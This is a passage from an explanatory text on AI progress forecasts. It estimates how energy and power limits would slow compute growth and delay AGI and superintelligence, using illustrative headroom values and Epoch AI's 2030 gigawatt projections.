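The same formula can convert an energy limit into a delay. If energy reduces the growth of computing from 3.5-fold a year to between 2.2- and 3.0-fold, the doubling time lengthens from seven months to between 8 and 11. If computing could grow only as fast as world energy use has, the doubling time would be about 47 years.

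These delays depend on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that software cannot take off by itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead allows AI to speed up its own development, but limits hardware and power. The result depends on the headroom, which is the computing that infrastructure can supply when AGI would arrive without these limits, divided by the computing AGI needs.

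- With a headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead of software and the limit has no effect.
- With a headroom of 2, AGI arrives on time, but the step from there to superintelligence takes longer.
- With a headroom of 0.75, both arrive late.

The three values are illustrations, but Epoch AI's figures for 2030 allow a rough comparison. If AGI needed exactly the 6-gigawatt run that the trend predicts for that year, the 2 to 45 gigawatts available to one developer would give a headroom between 0.3, at which AGI would be delayed, and 7.5, at which the power limit would have almost no effect. The central estimate of 8 gigawatts gives a headroom of 1.3, so AGI would arrive on schedule and the power shortage would begin soon afterwards.
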